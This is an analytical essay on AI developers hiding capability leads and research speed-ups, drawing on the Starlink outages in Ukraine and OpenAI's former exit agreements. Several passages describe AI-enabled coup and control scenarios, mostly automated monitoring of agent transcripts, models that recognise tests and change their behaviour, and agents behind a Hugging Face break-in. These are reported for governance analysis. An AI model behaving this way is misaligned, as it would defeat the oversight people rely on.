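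The most practical objection is that announcing a lead may speed up rivals. Thompson accepts that some policies fail if even their outline becomes public, and this may apply to a new capability, because competitors who learn that something is possible also learn that it is worth pursuing. This is a serious argument against telling the whole world immediately, but a weaker one against telling a regulator, a legislative committee or the makers of vulnerable software, which makes the secret less deep without advertising it. The objection also weakens once the news is out. After Mills's report, every rival had reason to believe that Anthropic and OpenAI had far stronger models in reserve, so silence about their existence no longer protected much.

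Pozen accepts that deep secrecy might do some good, as when a public health agency discovers a new virus and says nothing for a while because it does not yet know how dangerous the virus is and fears causing a panic. But the agency's expertise is in disease, and it has no special skill in weighing the risk of panic against people's chance to protect themselves. Likewise, in March 2026 Anthropic probably knew better than anyone what Mythos Preview could do, but this did not qualify it to decide alone whether the risk of a faster race outweighed other people's need for a warning.

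## A concealed speed-up of AI research at one developer

Anthropic's secrecy about Mythos Preview covered a single model, and anyone who learned that the model existed could ask what it could do. A developer could also hide how fast its research is moving. In concealed acceleration, a developer's own AI speeds up its AI research and the developer does not tell outsiders. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But the leading companies say openly that they want AI to do their research, and outsiders have few ways to tell how far they have got.

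Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of the argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In their argument, AI speeds up AI research, the developer keeps the gains in-house, its lead compounds, and elected bodies learn of it too late to act. Any of these premises could be false.

### The premises

The speed-up would come from using each AI model to help build the next. A model helps engineers write code, prepare training data and run experiments. The better model that results then replaces it, and each round leaves a little less for people to do. Stix and colleagues point out that, to do much of this work, a model may need permission to change the company's code without an engineer's approval.

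Part of this loop already exists. By mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But research needs more than code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. CORE-Bench, for instance, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. A company with a model that does this well could still spend most of its time waiting for chips or people.

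A developer may gain more by using a model that can do AI research in its own laboratory than by selling it, because AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour it employs. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling the model would also let rivals use it.

The evidence that companies hold models back is thin, as Stix and colleagues admit. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. These cases show that long delays are normal, but not that a company hid a model to get ahead. OpenAI spent some of the Voice Engine delay on safety work.

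Stix and colleagues use an example to show how a lead compounds. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so after a year a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that a developer's own AI raises this to nine times a year. Efficiency then triples every six months, so the developer makes a year's progress in half the time. They call this tripling the rate, but it doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, with a year's progress taking four months. The mistake doesn't affect the argument. The example also holds the new speed constant, whereas in practice it would rise if better AI kept speeding up research, and diminishing returns would lower it.

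Elected bodies would learn of the speed-up too late because the public trend would be misleading. For about a decade, anyone could extrapolate AI progress from the models that developers released, but better models kept for internal use do not appear in that record.

### How large the gap could get

The non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Suppose a developer's best internal model is always L months ahead of the best model outsiders can use, and time horizons double every D months. The internal model is L/D doublings ahead, so its horizon is 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as long as the public model's. The table starts from a public model with a horizon of sixteen hours and counts forty hours to a working week.

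| Release lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Gap | Horizon of the internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.7 times | 27 hours |
| 9 months | 4 months | 4.8 times | 76 hours, nearly two weeks |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.8 times | 45 hours, just over a week |
| 9 months | 2 months | 22.6 times | 362 hours, about nine weeks |

All the inputs are assumptions. Four months is close to the recent trend that Anthropic described in June 2026. Two months represents a developer whose own AI has doubled its pace, but nobody has reported an internal doubling time that short. Sixteen hours is METR's minimum estimate for Mythos Preview and was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so nobody could currently test the larger figures in the table. A model that handles tasks five times as long is not five times as dangerous. The formula is useful for showing how the two quantities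 interact.

A developer that speeds up but releases its models after three months leaves a smaller gap than a slower developer that waits nine months. The gap becomes very large only when progress is fast and the delay is long. While a developer releases no models, the gap doubles every D months.

Hiding the rate of progress matters more than hiding one model. Outsiders who know the pace can estimate roughly what an unreleased model can do and correct the estimate when the model appears. If they know the lag is nine months but don't know that the doubling time has fallen from four months to two, they will put the gap between released and internal models at 4.8 times when it is really 22.6 times. Because each model is nine months old when it is released, every release in the first nine months after the speed-up would still fit the old trend. Outsiders would also misjudge how much time they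 have left to act.

A developer can keep its rate of progress private, as OpenAI did for years with its pretraining scores. That was not concealed acceleration as defined here, because OpenAI attributed the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to causes other than its own AI.

### Whether it could stay hidden

A developer can't hide a large data centre from satellites, but the building looks the same whether its chips answer customers' questions or run research agents. To detect a speed-up, an outsider would need to know how the developer divides its chips between these uses, which developers rarely disclose. Stix and colleagues add that a speed-up achieved through better software might need no extra hardware.

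Staff numbers would do little to reveal a concealed speed-up. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, on its most-used internal platform alone. Headcount does not include AI agents. If a company stopped hiring junior engineers or dismissed some, it could plausibly say that it wanted a smaller, stronger team.

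Leaks are more likely to expose a speed-up. A data leak revealed Mythos Preview, and more than two dozen people spoke to Axios about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. But it is harder to prove that research has doubled in speed than to prove that a model exists. An employee who made that claim in public would sound like they were advertising the company, and would need internal records to persuade a sceptical journalist. The number of people who know could also shrink. Stix and colleagues describe developers limiting a model to selected teams or to senior executives, and using AI agents in place of engineers leaves fewer people who could talk to reporters. Agents can still reveal secrets in other ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

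Developers have a reason to disclose a speed-up to investors, because they need a great deal of capital and little would attract it better than evidence that research is accelerating. A private company can show that evidence to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement. This is harder for Anthropic because its shares have traded publicly since November 2026. American securities law forbids it to mislead shareholders but does not require it to publish everything they would like to know.

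A developer's products could also reveal the speed-up if they suddenly became much better than everyone else's. The developer could avoid this by releasing models only slightly better than its rivals' and withholding its better ones. It would lose some revenue, which it could afford only if its lead was large or its investors were patient.

A developer would probably struggle to hide a large speed-up for several years, because too many people and too much money would be involved. But hiding one for six to nine months looks feasible, and by the arithmetic above, that is long enough to matter if the internal doubling time has fallen.

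### What developers say about their own speed-up

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

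To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and separate Claude models assigned the grades, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. So Anthropic chose the records, and its own product did the grading. Even so, an increase from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is unlikely to come from grading errors alone. But a company that wanted a lower figure could get one by changing how it selected or described the tasks, and outsiders could not tell.

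Anthropic also reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent for research carried out by AI. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic explained that safety research often needs less computing power than training, so the share understates the effort. Neither percentage comes with a total, and a developer could double its research computing power without changing either.

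OpenAI made its own claim that month in a post called *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and directed the work. The news site Help Net Security noted that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. The system's performance on OpenAI's own tests is little evidence of how much faster the company as a whole now works.

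The published record of outside checks is mixed. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. This inaccuracy is also a reason for caution about the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

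METR's criticisms seem to have had some effect, since its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. But like the Risk Report, the updated review does not cover Mythos Preview. METR's review appeared in May, so even a competent outside evaluator was checking Anthropic's case for models that the company's researchers had already moved beyond.

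Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what employees get. The evaluators could pick their own sample of tasks, regrade it without Claude, and compare the result with how long projects actually take. That comparison would come closest to measuring a speed-up directly. The plan depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and a company with something to hide would presumably not make such an offer.

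### Why some doubt the speed-up

Some sceptics accept these figures but doubt that they imply a large speed-up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Even if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would work only about 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace, it would have to do the 90 per cent of work in which Claude at least collaborates about 2.25 times as fast. These calculations treat a share of tasks as a share of working time, which the index does not establish, but they do show that a high automation figure is compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to a very large one.

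The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. This supports the sceptics for now. But the company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code, and Stix and colleagues expect people to struggle to keep up as AI-written code accumulates. Anthropic's monitoring already depends heavily on AI. Mint reports that the company's system for checking completed work flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Human checks limit the speed-up, but people inside the company also rely on them to notice when something has gone wrong.

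Progress could also slow because new ideas need testing, and tests of large models use a lot of chips however quickly an AI thinks of the ideas. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. The Decoder describes a scenario in which Anthropic's growth curves flatten out, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. This is weak evidence, since a curve that is about to flatten looks much the same as one that is not.

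Competition is also a good reason to doubt that one developer will dominate the industry. If three or four companies automate their research at about the same time, none of them gets far ahead of the others, and customers may be content with cheaper models that trail the best by a few months. This is less reassuring for a government, because all the companies could develop capabilities that officials don't know about while remaining close to one another.

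Sceptics therefore have better reason to doubt that a lead will compound than to doubt that a developer could hide one. Stix and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that full automation of AI research was not yet feasible, and the 2026 index does not show that Anthropic has achieved it.

### Where a commercial lead becomes a political question

Any successful manufacturer speeds up its research with better tools, and trade secret law lets it hide the method. A compounding lead could make an AI developer extremely rich, which competition law can partly address. The concern becomes political when the lead includes abilities that normally belong to states, such as the advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis that Stix and colleagues mention. A democratic government with these abilities answers to voters, but a developer that acquires them through its own research has no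 electoral mandate.

The decisive step is withholding the pace of progress from elected bodies. If the same developer reported its pace to a legislature every month, it would have the same lead, and the legislators might do nothing, but voters could blame them for that. If the legislators don't know, nobody who represents the public has decided to let the lead grow. This is the basis of the case for making developers report on research automation. Whether a developer wrongs anyone by holding a lead it never uses is a separate question.

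Secrecy does more damage when AI progresses quickly, because legislatures take a long time to act. Parliament passed the Regulating Act about a year after the East India Company's admission of July 1772. Over a year, the time horizon of a developer's models would grow eightfold if it doubled every four months, and 64-fold if it doubled every two. Legislators who learned of the speed-up nine months late would be writing rules for models that the developer had long since replaced.

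Stix and colleagues also describe how such a lead could threaten elected governments. In one scenario, a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and so unintentionally gives the company political power. In another, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the newest model and use it for their own purposes. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse or inform on the others, but a coup that relied on AI would need very few. This second scenario depends on many suppositions, and no evidence suggests that anyone is attempting it. The first is more plausible, because it requires no bad intentions and governments already buy the companies' products.

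In either version, the company's own directors are best placed to overrule the decision to hide the pace of its research. A court could order the company to produce its records, but only after someone who knew enough to complain brought a case.

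## Starlink in Ukraine and a capability lead that is held but not used

A developer that hid a growing lead might never use it against anyone. Starlink can help us judge whether such a developer would still wrong people, because the company that owns it already had great power over strangers and reportedly used that power without telling them. That company is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Starlink is its network of thousands of low-orbit satellites, which provides internet access through small portable terminals. Two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for terminals, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it to talk to their commanders, fly drones and aim artillery.

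### Coverage near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk thought the attack could be a disaster for the world and "secretly told his engineers" to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast (quoted in Snopes, 2023).

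Musk replied that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. He said he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine for coverage because granting it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson corrected himself twice in two days (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct*). He first wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea. He then wrote that, according to Musk, the policy was in place before the attack, "but the Ukrainians did not know it".

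The corrected accounts still conflict. According to Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, the *Washington Post*, which had published an extract from the book, added a note that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast. Musk says nobody had ever switched it on. Disabling coverage would have taken away an existing service, while declining to extend it would only have refused further help. But by Isaacson's corrected account, SpaceX had set a limit on coverage, and the Ukrainians planned an attack beyond it without knowing it existed.

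### The order during the Kherson counteroffensive

Reuters (2025) reported another episode, from about 30 September 2022, when Ukraine's army was retaking territory in the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas, including part of Donetsk. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook both the town and the city of Kherson.

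SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. In March 2025 Musk had written about shutting off the service, "We would never do such a thing." The three inside sources are anonymous, and Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or exactly how long the outage lasted. A signals specialist remembered several hours, and a drone expert several days. But people at the front described an outage, and all three sources agreed on who had ordered it, so the account is probably right in outline. Musk's motive may have been decent. The sources believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior American officials shared.

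### Who knew, and what the contracts changed

Ukrainian troops noticed the Kherson outage at once but could not tell whether a technical fault, sabotage or something else had caused it. Their officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. The press soon reported an outage, and on 7 October Musk wrote that what was happening on the battlefield was "classified". The public therefore knew about the outage but not about Musk's order, which by Pozen's measures was a deep secret for almost three years.

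The Crimea story came out sooner, in September 2023, about a year after the event. Kennedy notes in *Walter Isaacson, Elon Musk and the author's dilemma* that Ronan Farrow had already written about it in a *New Yorker* profile. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to prevent Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks, but did not explain how.

Congress seems to have learned of both episodes from the press. In a November 2026 letter to Musk, two senators still relied on the Reuters report for the history (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). They cited it for restrictions near Crimea, although Reuters treats Kherson as a separate case.

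In mid-2023 the US Department of Defense agreed to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, under a contract that the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million. Neither side published the terms. The government also bought Starshield, SpaceX's military service. The senators say Starshield was meant partly to give the armed forces more reliable communications under government control.

The new arrangement did not settle who was in charge. Between 13 and 24 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield lost their connection at high speeds, which disrupted air defences while Russia was attacking cities. International Business Times UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026) reports the conflicting accounts. Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president made such decisions. President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon".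 The defence secretary suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service. According to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had given the order. In a letter to the White House, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) also referred to reporting that Musk had authorised the limits, but according to the headline of the article it cited, the order came from inside the White House.

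Musk did admit to restricting the civilian service. The Los Angeles Times article *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine had broken the rules by using Starlink for offensive drone strikes. An adviser to Ukraine's president replied that long-standing restrictions already made such use impossible.

### The kind master

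The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an idea that goes back to the Roman republic, usually called republican freedom. On the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free if nobody obstructs them. Pettit's standard counterexample to this view is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, since he lives as he does only because his master allows it.

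Pettit calls this condition domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his definition, that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. The definition fits the Kherson order closely. Musk could cut the connection without anyone's agreement, and Ukraine could not punish him because it had no adequate replacement for Starlink.

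A dominated person often changes their behaviour even when nothing happens to them. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of someone who praises a bad-tempered spouse to avoid an outburst. Reuters reports that Kyiv worked to charm Musk after the outage, and in November 2022 the minister who had first asked for terminals publicly expressed trust in the service. A month earlier Musk had complained that SpaceX could not fund the service indefinitely, then announced the next day that it would keep paying, a decision in which Ukraine had no say.

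Interference isn't always domination. An alcoholic who asks a friend to lock up the drink loses an option but remains in charge, because the friend is following his instructions. The question is therefore whether the people affected control the power. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that citizens control a state only if they share that control equally, it doesn't depend on the rulers' goodwill, and it is effective enough that people who lose out can attribute their loss to bad luck instead of a hostile will. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a simpler test for AI governance, which is whether the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override a decision.

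A contract could have given Ukraine some of this control, for example by requiring SpaceX to give notice before changing coverage and to accept an arbitrator's ruling. In September 2022, Ukrainian officials could only call the Pentagon, which did not know or would not say what had happened.

### A lead that nobody uses

Suppose a developer has a model that can break into most hospital networks, but never uses it to do so and tells no outsider about it. Anthropic's position in early 2026 was similar but less extreme, because some government testers knew about Mythos Preview before the public did.

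The developer dominates people only if its lead lets it interfere with them. A model that is better only at mathematics gives its owner no power over a hospital. A small lead in hacking may not either, if the hospital's defenders have tools that are nearly as good. The size and growth of the lead therefore matter, as they did for concealed acceleration.

By Pettit's definition, a developer dominates outsiders if it could use a secret model without being traced or stopped, however scrupulous its staff may be. The law already forbids breaking into hospitals, but investigators who do not know that a model exists are unlikely to suspect its owner. The law against running people over is easier to enforce because the police can usually trace a car, and nobody thinks that every driver dominates every pedestrian. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself traced the attack to its own agents.

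People can be dominated without anyone having wronged them, because a wrong requires someone who should have acted differently. Even a kind master wrongs his slave by keeping him when he could free him. A developer can reduce its power over outsiders by deleting the model, helping others defend themselves against it, or giving a public body the right to inspect and restrict it. A developer that does none of these chooses to leave people exposed. If no competent public body exists, the legislature shares the blame, but the developer could still help others defend themselves.

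### Power without fear

The obvious objection is that a power nobody knows about causes neither fear nor deference. Hospital managers who have never heard of the model do not flatter its owner or censor themselves, so they escape much of what makes the slave's life degrading. Pettit himself expects that people will usually know when someone dominates them. The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), limits domination to social relationships that the weaker party depends on. Ukraine clearly depends on Starlink, but it is hard to see how a hospital depends on a company it has never dealt with.

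This objection removes part of the complaint. A secret power spares people the humiliation of pleasing its holder, so in one respect they are better off than Ukraine's ministers were. But people can't protect themselves from a power they don't know about. The troops around Beryslav might have planned for a backup if they had known that one man could cut their connection. In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Pettit compares people's options to doors, and thinks people are free only if nobody can easily shut, block or hide one of them. SpaceX's unannounced limit near Crimea comes close to hiding a door, since the Ukrainians found out where the limit was only when they tried to cross it.

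### Does only the probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend negative liberty, replied to Pettit in the collection *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008). They measure people's freedom by the combinations of actions open to them and how likely others are to prevent those actions. The slave is less free on their account too, because he probably cannot both insult his master and go unpunished. But if there were no chance that the master would interfere, the slave would lose no freedom. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule his neighbours but has no wish to and goes off to live alone. Kramer sees no reason to call the neighbours unfree when the giant is so unlikely to trouble them.

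On this view, an unused lead reduces freedom only to the extent that someone may use it, and that chance can be larger than it looks. Suppose the present managers would never misuse the model, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else gets control of it through a sale, a theft or a change of leadership. If one in five of these newcomers would misuse it, the chance of it reaching such a person is 2 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over five years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the risk depends on who might get control later as well as on the present managers' character.

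Carter and Kramer's approach also gives outsiders a reason to want disclosure, because only the developer can estimate the probability even roughly while the model is secret. Musk's quick help in February 2022 was a poor guide too, since anyone judging by it would probably have put the chance of a battlefield shutdown that autumn close to zero.

The two sides still disagree about a developer whose conscience makes misuse as unlikely as an inspector would. Carter and Kramer would say that outsiders are equally free either way, while Pettit would say that only the inspector makes them free. Pettit is right that outsiders have a separate complaint when their safety depends on someone else's character. But if misuse is very unlikely, that complaint is minor and could not justify burdens on the developer as heavy as a serious risk would. In practice, regulators can rarely tell how strong a company's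 conscience is, so both views favour an outside check.

### Every possible coalition

Thomas Simpson, a British philosopher, argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, any group of people who could overpower someone by acting together dominates him, even if they have never met. The police cannot prevent this, because their power depends on enough people continuing to support them. If Simpson is right, a developer's domination of hospitals would not be unusual, because everyone is dominated.

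Lovett and Pettit replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018) that domination requires an agent that already has the power to interfere. A crowd of strangers would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and organise, so it has only the possibility of acquiring that power. The laws and habits that people normally uphold also stand in its way.

Their reply seems sound, and it makes the case against a developer clearer. A company is an organised agent with managers, money and a chain of command, so it can't use the excuse available to a crowd of strangers. But the reply still protects a company that could build a dangerous model and hasn't.

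Simpson's point about cooperation also applies inside companies. An executive can misuse a model only if enough employees would go along with it. At SpaceX, the engineer who received Musk's order told his colleagues, "We have to do this," and they complied, though the decision shocked some employees. If enough of them had been willing to refuse, Musk would have had less power over the battlefield. When a developer's AI agents can carry out such an order, fewer people are in a position to refuse it.

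### What secrecy adds

Outsiders cannot challenge or control a capability lead they don't know about. Keeping a lead secret from every outsider wrongs people even if they would have let the developer keep the model, because the developer has made that choice for them. But a lead can be secret from the public and still be under outside control if a public body knows about it and has the authority to restrict it.

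A short silence may even reduce a developer's power. If the developer reports flaws to the makers of the vulnerable software and waits for them to release fixes before announcing its model, it loses the ability to exploit those flaws. The public hears nothing at first in either case, but a developer that doesn't report the flaws can still exploit them.

Secrecy is also only one obstacle to control. Rost's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend and whose method is a trade secret. He thinks compulsory disclosure would fix most of its legitimacy problem, but that defendants would also need a right to contest its results. He adds that even full access might not be enough for the most capable models, because some recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an inspector could still misjudge what they would do.

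### A lead that everyone knows about

Disclosing a capability without putting its use under outside control can make others defer even more to the company that holds it. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Starlink was the backbone of the Ukrainian army and that "their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". An AI developer that announced it could disable any hospital would be making something close to a threat, even if it promised never to do so.

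But people can respond to a power they know about. Reuters reports that Poland uses several satellite providers for security despite the cost, that Taiwan is developing its own network, and that some Italian officials want assurances that nobody can cut off their service. Hospitals that were warned about a model could also repair their systems or get a defensive model from another company.

The restrictions of October 2026 show the limits of knowledge alone. Ukraine noticed the problem quickly and complained publicly. Senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and officials said the limits were gone by 24 October. But on 12 November Ukraine reported new disruptions, which SpaceX attributed to technical problems. Later that month, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that SpaceX had failed to produce the records he had asked for, and gave it until 4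 January 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026). Unlike in 2022, American lawmakers knew what to ask about, but they could not quickly force an answer.

### A lead held by a state

Pettit thinks citizens who can vote out their government, sue it and question it through their representatives may control it well enough to remain free from domination. A powerful model in public hands could therefore threaten their freedom less than the same model in a company's hands, provided the legislature and courts know about it. If the executive hid the model from them, citizens would have no more control than they have over a company, and the state could combine the model with its police and soldiers, which no developer has.

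Foreigners gain much less from public ownership. Liccardo and his colleagues wrote that either a private contractor had made life-and-death decisions on its own, or the president had restricted the communications of an American ally. American voters can punish a president for such a restriction, but Ukrainians cannot. For them, having an enforceable treaty or contract matters most. Hamilton points out that republican theorists also want to protect states from domination by other states and multinational companies.

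A state that buys a service does not necessarily control it either. The United States has about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX. In 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt forced to consider whether it counted as notice to end the contract. A government that relied on one developer's model could be just as vulnerable, even if its own officials operated it.

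Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Musk in November 2026 that he would find it difficult to keep supporting funding for SpaceX's government-owned systems until he got satisfactory answers about Starshield. Himes is expected to become the committee's chairman in January, which would make the warning harder to ignore. Ukraine has no comparable leverage over SpaceX or Washington.

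## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to reveal a trade secret

The public learned of Musk's Kherson order because people who knew about it eventually talked to Reuters. When no public body can demand a company's records, outsiders depend on insiders like these. But employees usually promise confidentiality when they join, and trade secret law lets the company sue them if they reveal its secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take away the shares of former employees who criticised it.

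### Equity in exchange for silence

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike's first statement was "I resigned", and hardly any other former employees would talk. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which barred them for life from criticising the company and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many this was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, said publicly that he had given up his stake to avoid signing.

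Silicon Valley companies commonly ask employees to keep information confidential, but they rarely threaten to take back pay that employees have already earned. A ban on criticism also does not protect a training method. Because people who signed OpenAI's agreement could not mention it, those thinking of joining the company had no reason to ask about it.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Sam Altman acknowledged the clause the day after Piper's article appeared, but wrote that he "did not know this was happening", in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents that made his claim harder to believe. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's finding that a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told people to sign a release within 60 days to keep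 their equity. Kwon admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, some people had only a week to decide, and Altman had reportedly signed some of the clawback provisions himself.

Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause. In 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court in a formal declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025), but by then Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor.

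On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI had kept the policy for about five years while nobody could mention it, but gave it up within a week once people could read it, which suggests that the policy would have failed Kant's publicity test.

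### The letter and the complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, six of them anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems and had only weak duties to share it with governments. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal activity, whereas nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to accept four principles:

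- A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
- It will create an anonymous process for raising such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

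The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous process before going public, but only once a company had set one up.

The third principle makes a large exception for trade secrets. William Saunders, one of the signatories, defined these narrowly in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as facts about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Under that definition, staff could reveal how fast a company's research was moving. But the legal definition is wider. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) counts business plans and market strategies as possible trade secrets, so a company could treat its pace of research as one and say that the principle did not cover revealing it.

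The public charges that accompanied the letter were fairly general. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributes this to confidentiality obligations that kept the signatories from saying more. A company that silences its critics can then point out how little evidence they offer.

At least one anonymous whistleblower had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which became public in July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' lawyers, lists the alleged violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, and required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities. They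 also allegedly made staff waive the rewards that Congress created for people who report securities violations, and keep unlawful agreements secret.

An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the commission. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its contracts. The lawyers therefore wanted OpenAI fined too, although it was already changing its own contracts. These are one side's allegations, and the SEC does not usually say whether it is investigating.

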